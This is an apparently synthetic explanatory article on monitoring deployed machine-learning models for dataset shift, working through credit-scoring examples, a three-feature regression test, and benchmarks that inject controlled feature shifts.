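# Testing shift monitors and uncertainty methods on synthetic data with controlled feature shifts

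## What does a shift monitor do, and which shifts should it report?

A shift monitor compares the data a deployed machine-learning model receives with the data it was trained on, and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. Companies run these monitors because a model that did well on last year's cases can do badly on this year's, and because evidence of its errors often comes late. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, separates monitoring after the true outcomes arrive, when anyone can count the errors, from monitoring before they arrive, when only the inputs and the model's predictions are available. For the earlier stage, researchers have built monitors from statistical tests, explanations of the model's predictions, and estimates of its uncertainty. They test these monitors on data in which they have changed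 chosen features by a known amount.

Take a bank whose model estimates each loan applicant's chance of default. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe the usual arrangement: a customer who misses three payments within twelve months counts as a default, so the bank waits a year before it can compare predictions with outcomes. Suppose the model is very simple:

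$$f = 0.10 - 0.002\,(\text{age} - 40) + 0.2\,(\text{debt} - 0.3)$$

Here "debt" is the share of income that goes to repaying loans. The average applicant in the training data is 40 years old and has a debt share of 0.3, for which the model predicts a risk of 10%. During the year, the average age of applicants rises, and a new version of the form changes the codes for preferred card colour from letters to numbers. Card colour is unrelated to repayment, and the model does not use it. Should the monitor report both changes to the data?

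### Types of shift

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift, or distribution shift, as any difference between the old and new joint distributions $P(X,Y)$ of the inputs $X$ and the outcome $Y$. The joint distribution factors as $P(X)\,P(Y|X)$ or as $P(Y)\,P(X|Y)$, and the standard types of shift differ in which factor changes.

In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y|X)$ does not. For example, the bank sees more 50-year-olds, but a 50-year-old with a given debt share is as likely to default as before. In label shift, $P(Y)$ changes but $P(X|Y)$ does not. More people default, but the mix of ages and debts among defaulters stays the same, as does the mix among payers. In concept shift, $P(Y|X)$ changes, so an applicant with the same features now has a different risk of default. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the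 economy or loan policy as the common example. Prediction shift is a change in the distribution of $f(X)$, so unlike the other three, it depends on the model.

The categories of shift overlap. If label shift doubles the population's odds of default, then by Bayes' theorem each applicant's odds double too, and a 10% risk becomes about 18%. This changes $P(Y|X)$, so it is also a concept shift in the broad sense. Without labels, the types can be impossible to tell apart. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, the data alone are not enough to distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Papers also define the terms differently. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025) use "covariate shift" only for changes that do not come from single features alone, such as a new correlation between age and debt.

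A monitor tracks recorded values, which can change even when the people they describe do not. du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a new lender that runs a credit check on the whole population for marketing purposes. This adds one credit enquiry to everyone's record without changing their risk. They set such cases aside as having no real effect on accuracy, but that seems hasty, because a model that uses the enquiry count will now overstate everyone's risk.

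In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured the error that results when an analyst mistakes one source of shift for the other. Their model predicted which customers of a music service would cancel, and they estimated its F1-score (a measure that balances missed cases against false positives) by giving more weight to old labelled customers who resembled the new ones. When customers had really become less active, the estimate was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. When a failed database join had set the activity of half the rows to zero, the estimate was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change.

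### The basic tools

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of one variable. For each value, it computes the share of each sample at or below that value. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution. With enough data, even trivial differences become statistically significant. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 clients goes from 50% to 50.5%, and the p-value is 0.15%.

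Credit analysts more often use the Population Stability Index (PSI). They sort a feature into groups and compute

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (P_j - q_j)\ln\frac{P_j}{q_j},$$

where $q_j$ is the share of group $j$ when the bank built the model and $P_j$ its share now. By the usual rule of thumb a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value above 0.25 a substantial one. The half-point rise in the share of men gives 0.0001. This looks more sensible than the KS verdict, but the fixed thresholds take no account of sample size, and that causes trouble when samples are small.

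Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, drew 30 daily batches from the reference data, so nothing had shifted. With ten groups per feature and an alarm threshold of 0.2, PSI raised alarms on all 30 days for batches of 50 people and on an average of 1.6 days for batches of 200. Against a large reference sample, chance produces a PSI of about $9/n$ for a batch of $n$, which is 0.18 at 50 and 0.045 at 200. This explains most of the result. Singh's KS figures seem doubtful. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on about 1.5 of the 30 days even for a single feature, but the study reports at most 0.4, and its figures are identical with and without a correction for testing many features.

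PSI, the most widely used index in credit scoring, also becomes infinite when a group exists in only one of the two samples. The new codes for card colour would create such groups, so PSI would be infinite for the least important change on the form.

Credit analysts normally apply both tools to one feature at a time. The classifier two-sample test covers all the features together. An analyst labels old rows 0 and new rows 1, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and measures its AUROC on held-out rows. A value near 0.5 means the classifier cannot find a difference. The same procedure works on the model's predictions or on explanations of them, which is how Mougan and colleagues use it.

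Those explanations are usually Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among the features. For feature $j$ out of $p$,

$$S_j=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(p-|T|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{j\})-v(T)\bigr].$$

$N$ is the set of all features, and $v(T)$ is the average prediction for someone with this applicant's values on the features in $T$, minus the average prediction overall. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is the average change in the prediction when $j$ is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the applicant's features one at a time. The values add up to the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction (the efficiency property). A feature that never changes the prediction has a value of zero (the uninformativeness property), although with correlated features this depends on the variant of Shapley value.

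If the bank's features are independent, an applicant of 60 with a debt share of 0.4 gets −0.04 for age, +0.02 for debt and 0 for card colour. These sum to −0.02, which matches the drop in predicted risk from 10% to 8%.

A prediction interval is a range built to contain the true value for a stated share of new cases, say 90%. For a borrower, it might cover the amount still unpaid after a year. Some monitors treat wider intervals as a warning. The 90% coverage holds only while new cases resemble old ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) point out in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that methods for restoring that coverage after a shift assume either covariate or label shift, an assumption users cannot verify.

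### Four meanings of a "meaningful" shift

Authors who call a shift meaningful may have any of four things in mind.

They may mean that the inputs changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues use their measures only to detect such a change, and they state that they do not examine the effect on predicted defaults.

A shift may mean a change in the model's behaviour, where its predictions, or the way it arrives at them, have a new distribution. A deployed model is a fixed function, so its behaviour changes only if its inputs do, but the inputs can change a lot with little effect on the predictions. Du Pisanie and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers and then shifted two features with opposite effects on risk. The share of customers without recent credit enquiries rose from 30% to 40%, which lowers risk, and the share with no credit card from another provider fell from 50% to 30%, which raises it. The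 average probability of default went from 9.92% to 9.69%. In a control run with no shift it went to 10.08%, so the two changes moved the average hardly more than chance did. Mougan and colleagues would still count a case like this as a change in behaviour, which they call explanation shift, because the Shapley values of both features shift even where their sum does not.

Or they may mean that performance fell. Podkopaev and Ramdas define the risk $R(f)$ as the model's expected loss and call a shift harmful when

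$$R_{\text{new}}(f) > R_{\text{old}}(f) + \varepsilon,$$

where the user picks the tolerance $\varepsilon$ in advance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise measures harm as excess over the original risk. The verdict then depends on the loss.

In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained three models on LendingClub loans from 2013 and applied them to loans from 2016, by which time the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models ranked applicants as well as before, with a best AUROC of 0.652 within 2013 and 0.659 on 2016. Their Brier scores, the mean squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, worsened by 0.047 to 0.049. Much of that may reflect the higher default rate, since predicting each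 year's actual default rate for every applicant would also have given a Brier score 0.047 worse in 2016. The models' predicted probabilities were still too low for 2016, so a bank that sets interest rates from them could not treat this shift as harmless, although a bank that only ranks applicants could.

The fourth meaning is that the relation of $Y$ to $X$ changed, which is concept shift.

The loan model shows how these can differ. Suppose the bank tolerates a gap of one percentage point between the average predicted and actual default rates. Suppose also that the formula is correct up to age 65, but that 70-year-olds have always defaulted at a rate of 9%, while the formula predicts 4% because the training data included almost none of them.

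| Event | Inputs changed | Model's behaviour changed | Performance fell | Relation of Y to X changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card colour gets new codes | yes | no | no | no |
| Average age rises to 50, nobody over 65 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Half of the applicants are now 70 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Recession adds 5 points to everyone's risk | no | no | yes | yes |
| New insolvency law adds half a point | no | no | no | yes |

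A monitor that detects every change in the inputs and nothing else is right about all five events on the first meaning, four on the second, two on harm, and none on concept shift. A monitor that follows the model's behaviour perfectly does slightly better on harm, with three out of five. Readers therefore learn very little from a benchmark's "accuracy at detecting meaningful shifts" unless the benchmark specifies which column it scores.

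Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should report harmful shifts, since needless alarms cost money and a covariate or label shift may do no damage. This is hard to dispute when the decision is whether to retrain a model, but their method needs at least some true labels. Mougan and colleagues monitor the model's behaviour instead, because nobody can reliably estimate performance without labels or further assumptions. The recession row shows the difficulty. Inputs and predictions stay the same, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes indicators that detect shifts in $P(X)$ as "blind to P(Y|X) changes".

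### Two uses of "spurious"

A spurious alarm is a fault of the monitor. It can occur when nothing has shifted, as on Singh's 30 days, or when a shift is harmless. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests a label-free statistic for tabular foundation models, which are large models pretrained to predict from tables. The statistic raised an alarm every time it was tested on a harmless shift in a credit-default dataset.

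A spurious correlation is something the model has learned. In statistics the term means a correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, surveyed the machine-learning literature and found that researchers seldom apply that definition. Researchers instead object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, would not be used by a human, or does social harm. One of the paper's examples is a model for detecting pneumonia that relied on a metal token in X-ray images. Technicians place the token on the patient before the X-ray, and its position differs slightly between hospitals.

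The two uses call for opposite responses from a monitor. Suppose the bank had once offered gold cards only to wealthy customers, and the model had learned to treat "gold" as a sign of low risk. The new codes would then make its predictions unreliable, and an alarm about card colour would be very useful. Whether a change in an irrelevant field deserves an alarm depends on whether the model relies on that field, which cannot be determined from the data alone.

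### Why researchers use synthetic data

It is rarely possible to tell from real records which of the four things happened. Shoeibi and colleagues could not say why defaults in their data rose, because the published file includes only loans whose outcome was already known and omits the length of each loan. The rise may reflect different borrowers, a selection effect or a mixture of the two. To learn what their diagnostics could have detected, they had to add artificial changes of three sizes to the relation between features and defaults. Only the largest, which altered 9.2% of the labels, produced a clear response.

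du Pisanie and colleagues prefer simulated data for the same reason: with simulated customers they decide whether a distribution changes. A designer who also writes the rule that generates $Y$ can go further and compute the harm. In the loan example the model understates the risk of 70-year-olds by 5 points, so when they make up half of the applicants the average prediction is 2.5 points too low. That is beyond the bank's tolerance, and the designer knows it without waiting a year for anyone to default.

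## How does a three-feature test separate harmful from harmless shifts?

Mougan and Nielsen (2022), in *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap*, describe an experiment small enough to check by hand, and Mougan Navarro's thesis repeats it with one more monitor in the comparison. The data have three independent features, each normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.1, so the standard deviation is 0.316. The outcome follows the rule

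$$Y = X_1^2 + X_2 + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. $X_3$ plays no part in it. The experiment uses 10,000 training rows and 10,000 test rows, and the model is a linear regression, which can fit the $X_2$ term exactly but can only approximate the square.

Both works write the noise as $N(0, 0.1)$. The calculations below use 0.1 as the variance, to match the notation for the features. Unless a figure is described as reported, its calculation appears in neither work and follows from the set-up by ordinary least-squares algebra.

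### The right answer for each feature

Write $z = X_1 - 1$ for the distance of $X_1$ from its mean. Then $X_1^2 = 1 + 2z + z^2$. In the training data $z^2$ averages 0.1 and is uncorrelated with $z$, so the best a linear model can do is to replace it with its average. With plenty of data the fitted model is therefore very close to

$$f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 - 0.9,$$

and its error is $Y - f = z^2 - 0.1 + \varepsilon$. On the training data this averages zero, and the mean squared error is 0.12. Of that, 0.10 is noise and 0.02 comes from the curve.

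The test then moves one feature up by five standard deviations (1.58) and recomputes $Y$ from the same rule. This is a pure covariate shift because the inputs change but the rule does not.

When $X_1$ moves, the average of $z^2$ rises from 0.1 to 2.6, so the model's predictions are on average 2.5 too low. The model's line has the right slope at the centre of the training data, but the true curve bends away from it farther out. When $X_2$ moves, the prediction and the outcome both rise by 1.58, so the error doesn't change. The training data contain no rows near the new average of $X_2$, but the model extrapolates correctly because the true relation is a straight line.

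$X_3$ has no effect on the outcome and almost none on the prediction. With 10,000 rows, its fitted coefficient typically differs from zero by about 0.01 due to chance, so a shift of 1.58 changes the predictions by about 0.02.

| After a shift of five standard deviations in | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in prediction | +3.16 | +1.58 | about ±0.02 |
| Average change in outcome | +5.66 | +1.58 | 0 |
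| Mean squared error (0.12 before) | 7.37 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| KS statistic on the shifted input | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| KS statistic on the predictions | 0.97 | 0.74 | about 0.01 |

Under Podkopaev and Ramdas's definition of harm, the shift in $X_1$ is harmful and the other two are harmless for any tolerance between 0.001 and 7. A KS test on the inputs raises three alarms, two of which are false because the shifts are harmless. A KS test on the predictions normally raises two, since a statistic of about 0.02 is enough to trigger an alarm with samples of this size. It correctly raises no alarm for $X_3$ but cannot distinguish the harmless shift in $X_2$ from the harmful one in $X_1$.

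### A used feature and a harmful shift

The model uses $X_2$, and its predictions would be much worse without it, but a shift in $X_2$ does no damage. The harm from a shift depends on how well the model fits the true relation where the new data lie, so knowing which features the model uses is not enough to predict it.

Whether a shift is harmful also depends on its size. If $X_1$ moves by $\delta$, the mean squared error rises by $\delta^4 + 0.4\,\delta^2$, which is 0.05 for a shift of one standard deviation and 0.32 for two. With a tolerance of 0.1, the first shift is harmless and the second is harmful, although the feature and the model are the same.

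The choice of model also affects which shifts are harmful. Adding a squared term to the regression makes the shift in $X_1$ harmless as well. Replacing the regression with a decision tree makes the shift in $X_2$ harmful, because a tree predicts a constant beyond its last split while the outcome keeps rising.

Whether a shift in $X_2$ is harmless also depends on recomputing the outcomes. Suppose the designer adds 1.58 to $X_2$ in the test data but keeps the old values of $Y$. The predictions still rise by 1.58 but the outcomes do not, so the mean squared error rises from 0.12 to 2.62. For $X_1$ it rises to 10.12. Keeping the old outcomes in effect changes the relation of $Y$ to $X$, so this is a concept shift, and moving $X_2$ becomes harmful. Mougan and Nielsen object to moving features by hand in real datasets because the true outcomes might have changed along with the inputs. The problem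 is easy to avoid in synthetic data, but it is unclear from their description of the experiment whether they avoided it.

Neither work derives which of the three shifts are harmful. Mougan Navarro concludes that his method identifies "the more meaningful features" behind the loss of performance, which could mean $X_2$ as well as $X_1$. In the house-price experiment in the same chapter, he chooses the features that count as right answers by their correlation with the target. This criterion is again closer to whether the model uses a feature than to whether a shift in that feature is harmful.

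### The reported scores

For the main comparison, the experiment replaces one feature at a time with evenly spaced numbers from −3 to 4, which range from about 13 standard deviations below the training mean to 9 above it. Each step produces a value from the monitor and a squared error from the model. Both works standardise these two series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then score the monitor by the average absolute gap between them, where a lower score is better.

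The thesis compares seven monitors. Doubt is the authors' own method, which measures how much predictions vary across models refitted on resampled data. NASA is an older method in the same family, and MAPIE is a package that builds intervals from errors on held-out rows. The other four compare distributions: KS and PSI on the inputs, a KS test on the predictions, and explanation shift.

| Reported score | $X_1$ (quadratic) | $X_2$ (linear) | $X_3$ (unused) | Mean |
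|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| NASA | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| MAPIE | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| KS | 0.96 | 0.35 | 1.39 | 1.24 |
| PSI | 0.95 | 1.39 | 1.46 | 1.29 |
| Prediction shift | 0.94 | 1.46 | 5.58 | 2.69 |
| Explanation shift | 0.98 | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.13 |

The uncertainty methods perform much better than the classical tests on these numbers, and Mougan Navarro concludes that Doubt follows the model's error better than the classical tests do. There are several reasons to be wary of the table.

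Prediction shift's score of 5.58 on $X_3$ is impossible under the stated procedure. The average absolute gap between two series that each have a standard deviation of 1 cannot exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only when one series is the mirror image of the other. Either the synthetic experiment used some other scaling or the figure is a mistake.

Two more entries seem to be misplaced. Both works state that KS and PSI each give the linear and unused features the same score, but the table lists KS scores of 0.35 for one and 1.39 for the other. The three KS scores also average 0.90, not the reported 1.24. Moving the 1.39 and the 1.46 in the $X_2$ column up one row would make the scores identical, as stated, and bring the means within 0.01 of the reported values.

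Standardising the curves is a more serious problem. The expected squared error ranges from 0.1 to about 253 along $X_1$, but with fresh outcomes it ranges only from 0.120 to 0.122 along $X_2$ and $X_3$. Standardising rescales all three curves to the same height, which hides whether a shift ruins the model or leaves it unharmed. The score measures only whether the monitor's curve has the same shape as the error curve, so a monitor that correctly stayed almost flat along $X_2$ would get no credit for it.

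The shapes of the error and interval-width curves also disagree with the reported scores. As the next calculation shows, the width of a bootstrap interval for a linear model grows roughly in proportion to distance, whereas squared error along $X_1$ grows with the fourth power of distance. After standardising, those two curves differ by about 0.5, but the reported score is 0.09. Along $X_2$ and $X_3$ the error is flat apart from noise, so any smooth monitor should score around 1. If the experiment kept the old outcomes, the expected scores would be about 0.2 on $X_1$, 0.2 on $X_2$ and 1 on $X_3$. The reported 0.09, 0.11 and 0.34 look a little more like this pattern. If so, moving $X_2$ was harmful by construction, and we can't use the good score on $X_2$ to judge whether Doubt can recognise a harmless shift in a used feature.

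### How much the refitted lines disagree

In the thesis, the uncertainty for a new case comes from a bootstrap. The software builds a new dataset by drawing rows from the training data at random, with replacement, and fits the model to it. It repeats this many times, and each refitted model makes a prediction for the new case. The uncertainty is the width of the range that holds the middle 95% of those predictions.

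For a linear model this width has a simple approximate formula. Take a case at distances $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ from the training means. The variance of the refitted predictions is about

$$\frac{0.12 + 2.0\,d_1^2 + 1.2\,d_2^2 + 1.2\,d_3^2}{10{,}000},$$

and the width is 3.92 times its square root.

The coefficient of 1.2 is the variance of the model's errors (0.12) divided by the variance of the feature (0.1). It is the same for $X_2$ and $X_3$ because the uncertainty of a slope does not depend on whether the true slope is 1 or 0. The coefficient for $X_1$ is higher because the largest errors occur at the extremes of $X_1$, where rows have the most influence on its slope. The curvature therefore has a small effect on the bootstrap.

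The interval width is 0.014 at the centre of the training data. After a shift of 1.58, it is 0.089 along $X_1$ and 0.069 along both $X_2$ and $X_3$. A monitor that warns when intervals widen would register a five- or sixfold increase in all three cases.

These numbers don't reflect the harm along $X_1$. The refitted models are also straight lines, so they all miss the curve in the same way. Their predictions agree to within about 0.09, but all are about 2.5 too low. With a million training rows, the width after the shift would fall to 0.009, but the average error would still be 2.5.

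If 0.1 is the standard deviation of the noise rather than its variance, the coefficients in the formula become 1.1 for $X_1$ and 0.3 for the other two. The width along $X_1$ is then nearly twice the width along $X_2$, but the widths along $X_2$ and $X_3$ remain equal.

Mougan and Nielsen define a fuller interval that adds an allowance for bias and noise. They note that this allowance is a single aggregate that does not vary with $x$. They estimate it from errors on the training data, where the curve has little effect. In this test, the allowance would bring the interval's width to about 1.36 at the centre, and the width would still round to 1.36 after a shift of 1.58 in any of the three features.

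The bootstrap can also easily rank the features wrongly. If $X_3$ had a training variance of 0.05, its coefficient in the formula would rise to 2.4, above the 2.0 for $X_1$. The same shift of 1.58 would then widen the interval most along $X_3$, which is unrelated to the outcome.

### The reported attributions

The last part of the experiment tests which features are responsible for the uncertainty. It adds 10 to all three features at once, a shift of about 32 standard deviations, and computes the Doubt uncertainty for both the test data and the shifted data. It then fits a second linear model to predict that uncertainty from the features, and explains the second model with Shapley values. For a linear model, the Shapley value of a feature is its coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean.

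After this shift, the first model's predictions are on average 100 too low, entirely because of the curve in $X_1$. The bootstrap width at the new location is about 0.8.

| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's average error | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Coefficient reported by Mougan and Nielsen | 0.0348 | 0.0050 | 0.0005 |
| Coefficient calculated from the formula above | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
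| Same, if 0.1 is the standard deviation of the noise | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

The reported coefficients rank $X_1$ first by a wide margin and $X_3$ last, and both works present this as a success. The calculation also ranks $X_1$ first, but not by much, and it gives $X_2$ and $X_3$ equal weight.

Part of the reason may be the way the experiment shifts the data. The features are independent within the original data and within the shifted data. But in the combined data, on which the second model is trained, the three features are either all near 1 or all near 11, so the correlation between any two is 0.996. The data determine the sum of the three coefficients very well, because that sum must account for the jump in uncertainty between the two groups. How the sum divides among the features depends on small differences within each group, so it is sensitive to chance.

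According to its documentation, doubt, the package that implements the method, by default refits the model as many times as the square root of the sample size, which is 100 times for 10,000 rows. The edges of the 95% range then depend on only a few refitted lines, so chance differences in the slopes of those lines affect the second model's coefficients. By a rough estimate, this moves each coefficient by up to 0.007 (one standard deviation). That is enough to make the coefficients of $X_2$ and $X_3$ look quite different when they should be equal. But it does not seem enough to explain a coefficient of 0.0005 for $X_3$, which is more than three standard deviations too low under either interpretation of the noise.

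The reported coefficients sum to 0.040. The expected sum is 0.079, or 0.049 if 0.1 is the standard deviation of the noise. The code may have used 0.1 as the standard deviation, since 0.049 is closer to the reported sum. Some other setting probably also differs from the published description. Both works report a single set of coefficients, with no spread over repeated runs. Repeating the experiment with twenty random seeds would quickly show whether the near-zero value for $X_3$ is typical.

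The Shapley values also contain a smaller discrepancy. For a case at (10, 10, 10), Mougan and Nielsen report 0.0291, 0.0042 and 0.0004. Their formula uses the distance from the training mean, which is 1, and gives 0.313, 0.045 and 0.005, about ten times as much. The reported values would fit a mean of about 9.2. All three are off by the same factor, so the ranking of the features does not change.

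Even if the reported attributions are right, they do not separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. The attribution to $X_2$ is about ten times the attribution to $X_3$, though neither feature contributes to the error.

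## How are controlled shifts built and labelled?

Larger benchmarks have the same parts as the three-feature test, in the same order:

1. Choose a generator. This can be a formula that produces all the data, or a real dataset to alter.
2. Train a model on unaltered data, then leave it fixed.
3. Choose a shift operator, such as adding a constant to one feature.
4. Set the severity.
5. Decide the ground-truth verdict, for example by measuring whether the model's error rises by more than the tolerance.
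6. Set aside an unshifted control, which goes through the same procedure without the operator.
7. Choose the sample size, meaning the number of rows the monitor receives at once.
8. Score the monitor's output against the verdict.

### What each operator leaves alone

This example again uses the bank's loan model and assumes that its formula gives the true risk at every age. The standard deviation is 10 years for age and 0.1 for the debt share. The average debt share is 0.3 at age 40 and falls by 0.005 with each further year of age.

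| Operator | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Move a mean: add 10 years to every age | Average age | The spread of ages and all other columns |
| Change a correlation: shuffle the debt column | Which ages go with which debts | The distribution of each feature on its own |
| Swap ranges: train on people under 40, test on people over 40 | Age, and everything related to it | Each row and its real outcome |
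| Add noise to debt | The spread of debt and its correlation with age | Average debt |
| Remove a feature: set every debt share to 0.3 | Debt no longer varies | The other columns and the outcomes |
| Resample groups: draw more self-employed applicants | The share of each group | The distribution within each group |
| Alter the labelling rule: add 5 points to everyone's risk | The outcomes | All inputs |

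Shuffling the debt column keeps the same values in each column, so a one-feature test has no change to detect. The predictions still change, because young applicants no longer tend to have high debts. Fewer people have both risk factors, and the standard deviation of predicted risk falls from 3.5 to 2.8 percentage points.

Swapping ranges keeps every row real, so the designer doesn't have to invent outcomes. Some tests of uncertainty methods swap ranges by sorting the rows on one feature and holding back those at the ends. The disadvantage is that debt shifts along with age, so age isn't the only feature that changes.

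Resampling can produce several types of shift, depending on how the designer defines the groups. Grouping by age gives a covariate shift, grouping by outcome gives a label shift, and grouping by something the bank does not record can give a concept shift. Suppose half of the applicants come from a region where 5% default and half from a region where 15% do, and the recorded features don't reveal the region. If the riskier region's share rises to three quarters, the risk for an applicant with the same recorded features goes from 10% to 12.5%.

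Some operators are used much more often than others. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 26 papers on choosing which inputs to label when labels are expensive. Eight of the papers used corrupted inputs, eleven used inputs altered by an attacker, two used natural shifts, and none used label shift. Convenience may partly explain this, since corrupting an existing dataset takes only a few lines of code.

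### Should the old outcomes stay?

A designer who shifts an input must decide whether to recompute the outcomes and whether to shift related features too. In one example, every applicant's age rises by 10 years and the bank's tolerance stays at one percentage point.

| | Predicted rate | Actual rate, old outcomes kept | Actual rate, outcomes recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age moves alone | 8% | 10% | 8% |
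| Age moves and debt follows | 7% | 10% | 7% |

Both versions of the shift are harmful if the designer keeps the old outcomes, but not if the designer recomputes them. The model and the new inputs are the same whether or not the designer recomputes the outcomes.

Whether to keep the old outcomes or recompute them depends on what the shift represents. If a software error adds 10 years to the recorded ages, the applicants are the same people and will default as often as before, so the old outcomes are correct. If the bank actually attracts older customers, the designer should recompute the outcomes. If a benchmark keeps the old outcomes but describes its shift as a change in the population, the shift is mislabelled.

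Adding noise raises the same problem, though less obviously. Suppose the designer adds noise to the recorded debts, with the same variance as the true debts of people of the same age. Among those people, a recorded difference of 0.1 corresponds to a true difference of 0.05 on average. If the designer keeps the old outcomes, the slope of default against recorded debt halves. This is a concept shift, although papers usually list added noise under covariate shift.

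Keeping the original label is easier to defend with images. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) built a system that chooses how to respond to signs of drift, and they trained part of it on synthetic shifts. One of their datasets, Camelyon17, contains tissue images from several hospitals. Their covariate operator changes the stain colours and keeps the label, which is reasonable because stain colour doesn't determine whether the tissue contains a tumour. The argument weakens as severity rises, because enough blur removes the evidence for the label from the image. Lamaakal and colleagues claim only that the relation of $Y$ to $X$ stays "approximately stable".

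Whether related features move with the shifted feature also affects how easy a shift is to detect. In the original data, the average 50-year-old has a debt share of 0.25. If age moves alone, that average becomes 0.30, and a classifier two-sample test can use this mismatch as well as the higher ages. If both features are normally distributed, the best possible classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.79 when age moves alone and 0.76 when debt share moves with it, so the shift is harder to detect when both columns change. Benchmarks that move features in isolation may therefore overstate how well monitors detect real changes in a population.

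### *Failing Loudly* and its rerun

Many later benchmarks follow the pattern of *Failing Loudly*, which Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton published in 2019. They tested shift detectors on altered versions of two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, reran part of the study. They describe ten shift types in five families:

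- Gaussian noise, at three intensities
- rotation, translation and zoom, at three intensities
- adversarial changes, which are small changes to pixels chosen to make a classifier fail
- class knock-out, which removes images of some classes
- two combinations of image changes with knock-out

Each shift affects 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images, and the rerun repeats each comparison on five random splits of the data.

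The rerun covers three tests. One applies a KS test to every pixel and corrects for the number of tests, and another applies KS tests to 32 random combinations of pixels. The third is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares all the pixels jointly through a measure of similarity between images. Pullu and colleagues report the share of comparisons in which each test detected the shift, with 1,000 images per sample:

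| Shift family | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | 100% for all three tests | About 60% for all three tests |
| Class knock-out | MMD 60%, KS tests at most 27% | MMD 27%, KS tests at most 13% |
| Adversarial | not stated in figures | MMD 7%, both KS tests 0% |

The adversarial result is the most worrying, because an attacker chooses those changes to cause errors. But the difference between 7% and 0% means very little, because it is a single detection out of 15, and a test at a 5% significance level should raise about that many alarms by chance.

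Removing a class is a label shift, because it changes the mixture of classes but not how the images in the remaining classes look. Pullu and colleagues therefore seem wrong to attribute the knock-out results to a change in how images look within each class. A test on the inputs can still detect the shift with enough data, because the mixture of classes affects the distribution of pixels.

In the rerun with Gaussian noise, detecting the shift took more images when the noise affected a smaller share of them. The median p-value of the pixel-by-pixel KS test fell below 5% from 50 images when the noise affected all of them, from 200 when it affected half, and only at 10,000 when it affected a tenth. This roughly matches theory. If a share $\phi$ of the rows changes, the largest gap between the two cumulative curves shrinks to $\phi$ times its full size, so the sample needed to detect it grows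 as $1/\phi^2$. Starting from 50 images, that gives 200 for a half and 5,000 for a tenth. The observed 10,000 seems consistent with the predicted 5,000, because the rerun appears to have tested no sample sizes between 1,000 and 10,000. A claim that a method "cannot detect" a shift of a given severity is therefore hard to interpret without a sample size.

The combined family's percentages aren't comparable with those of the other families. At 10%, two of the tests detected the combined shift from 50 images, while no test detected image changes or knock-out alone at any sample size. The percentage probably applies only to the image changes, and the knock-out is always complete. If so, "10%" is a much larger shift in this family than in the others.

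Pullu and colleagues reproduced the original detection rates with an average error of 0.03 to 0.05, depending on the test. The largest errors, about 0.14, were for the random combinations of pixels, and the team could not fully explain one of them.

### Taking features away

Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *TabFSBench*, study what happens when a feature disappears, as when a sensor fails. They train models on twelve tabular datasets and remove features at test time in four scenarios:

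- a single feature at a time
- several features, starting with the most relevant
- several features, starting with the least relevant
- random sets of features, averaged over up to 10,000 combinations for each number removed

They measure relevance by the feature's correlation with the outcome, and severity by the share of features removed.

Most models cannot accept a missing column, so the benchmark fills it with the training average, or with the most common value for a categorical feature. Cheng and colleagues argue that filling it with zero would add an artificial shift to the data. Their choice reduces this shift but doesn't remove it, because every row still gets the same value. For a symmetric feature, the KS statistic between the original and filled columns is about 0.5. The filled values also ignore the remaining features. In the loan example, 60-year-olds have an average debt share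 of 0.2 and an average risk of 4%, but the model predicts 6% for them when every debt share is set to 0.3.

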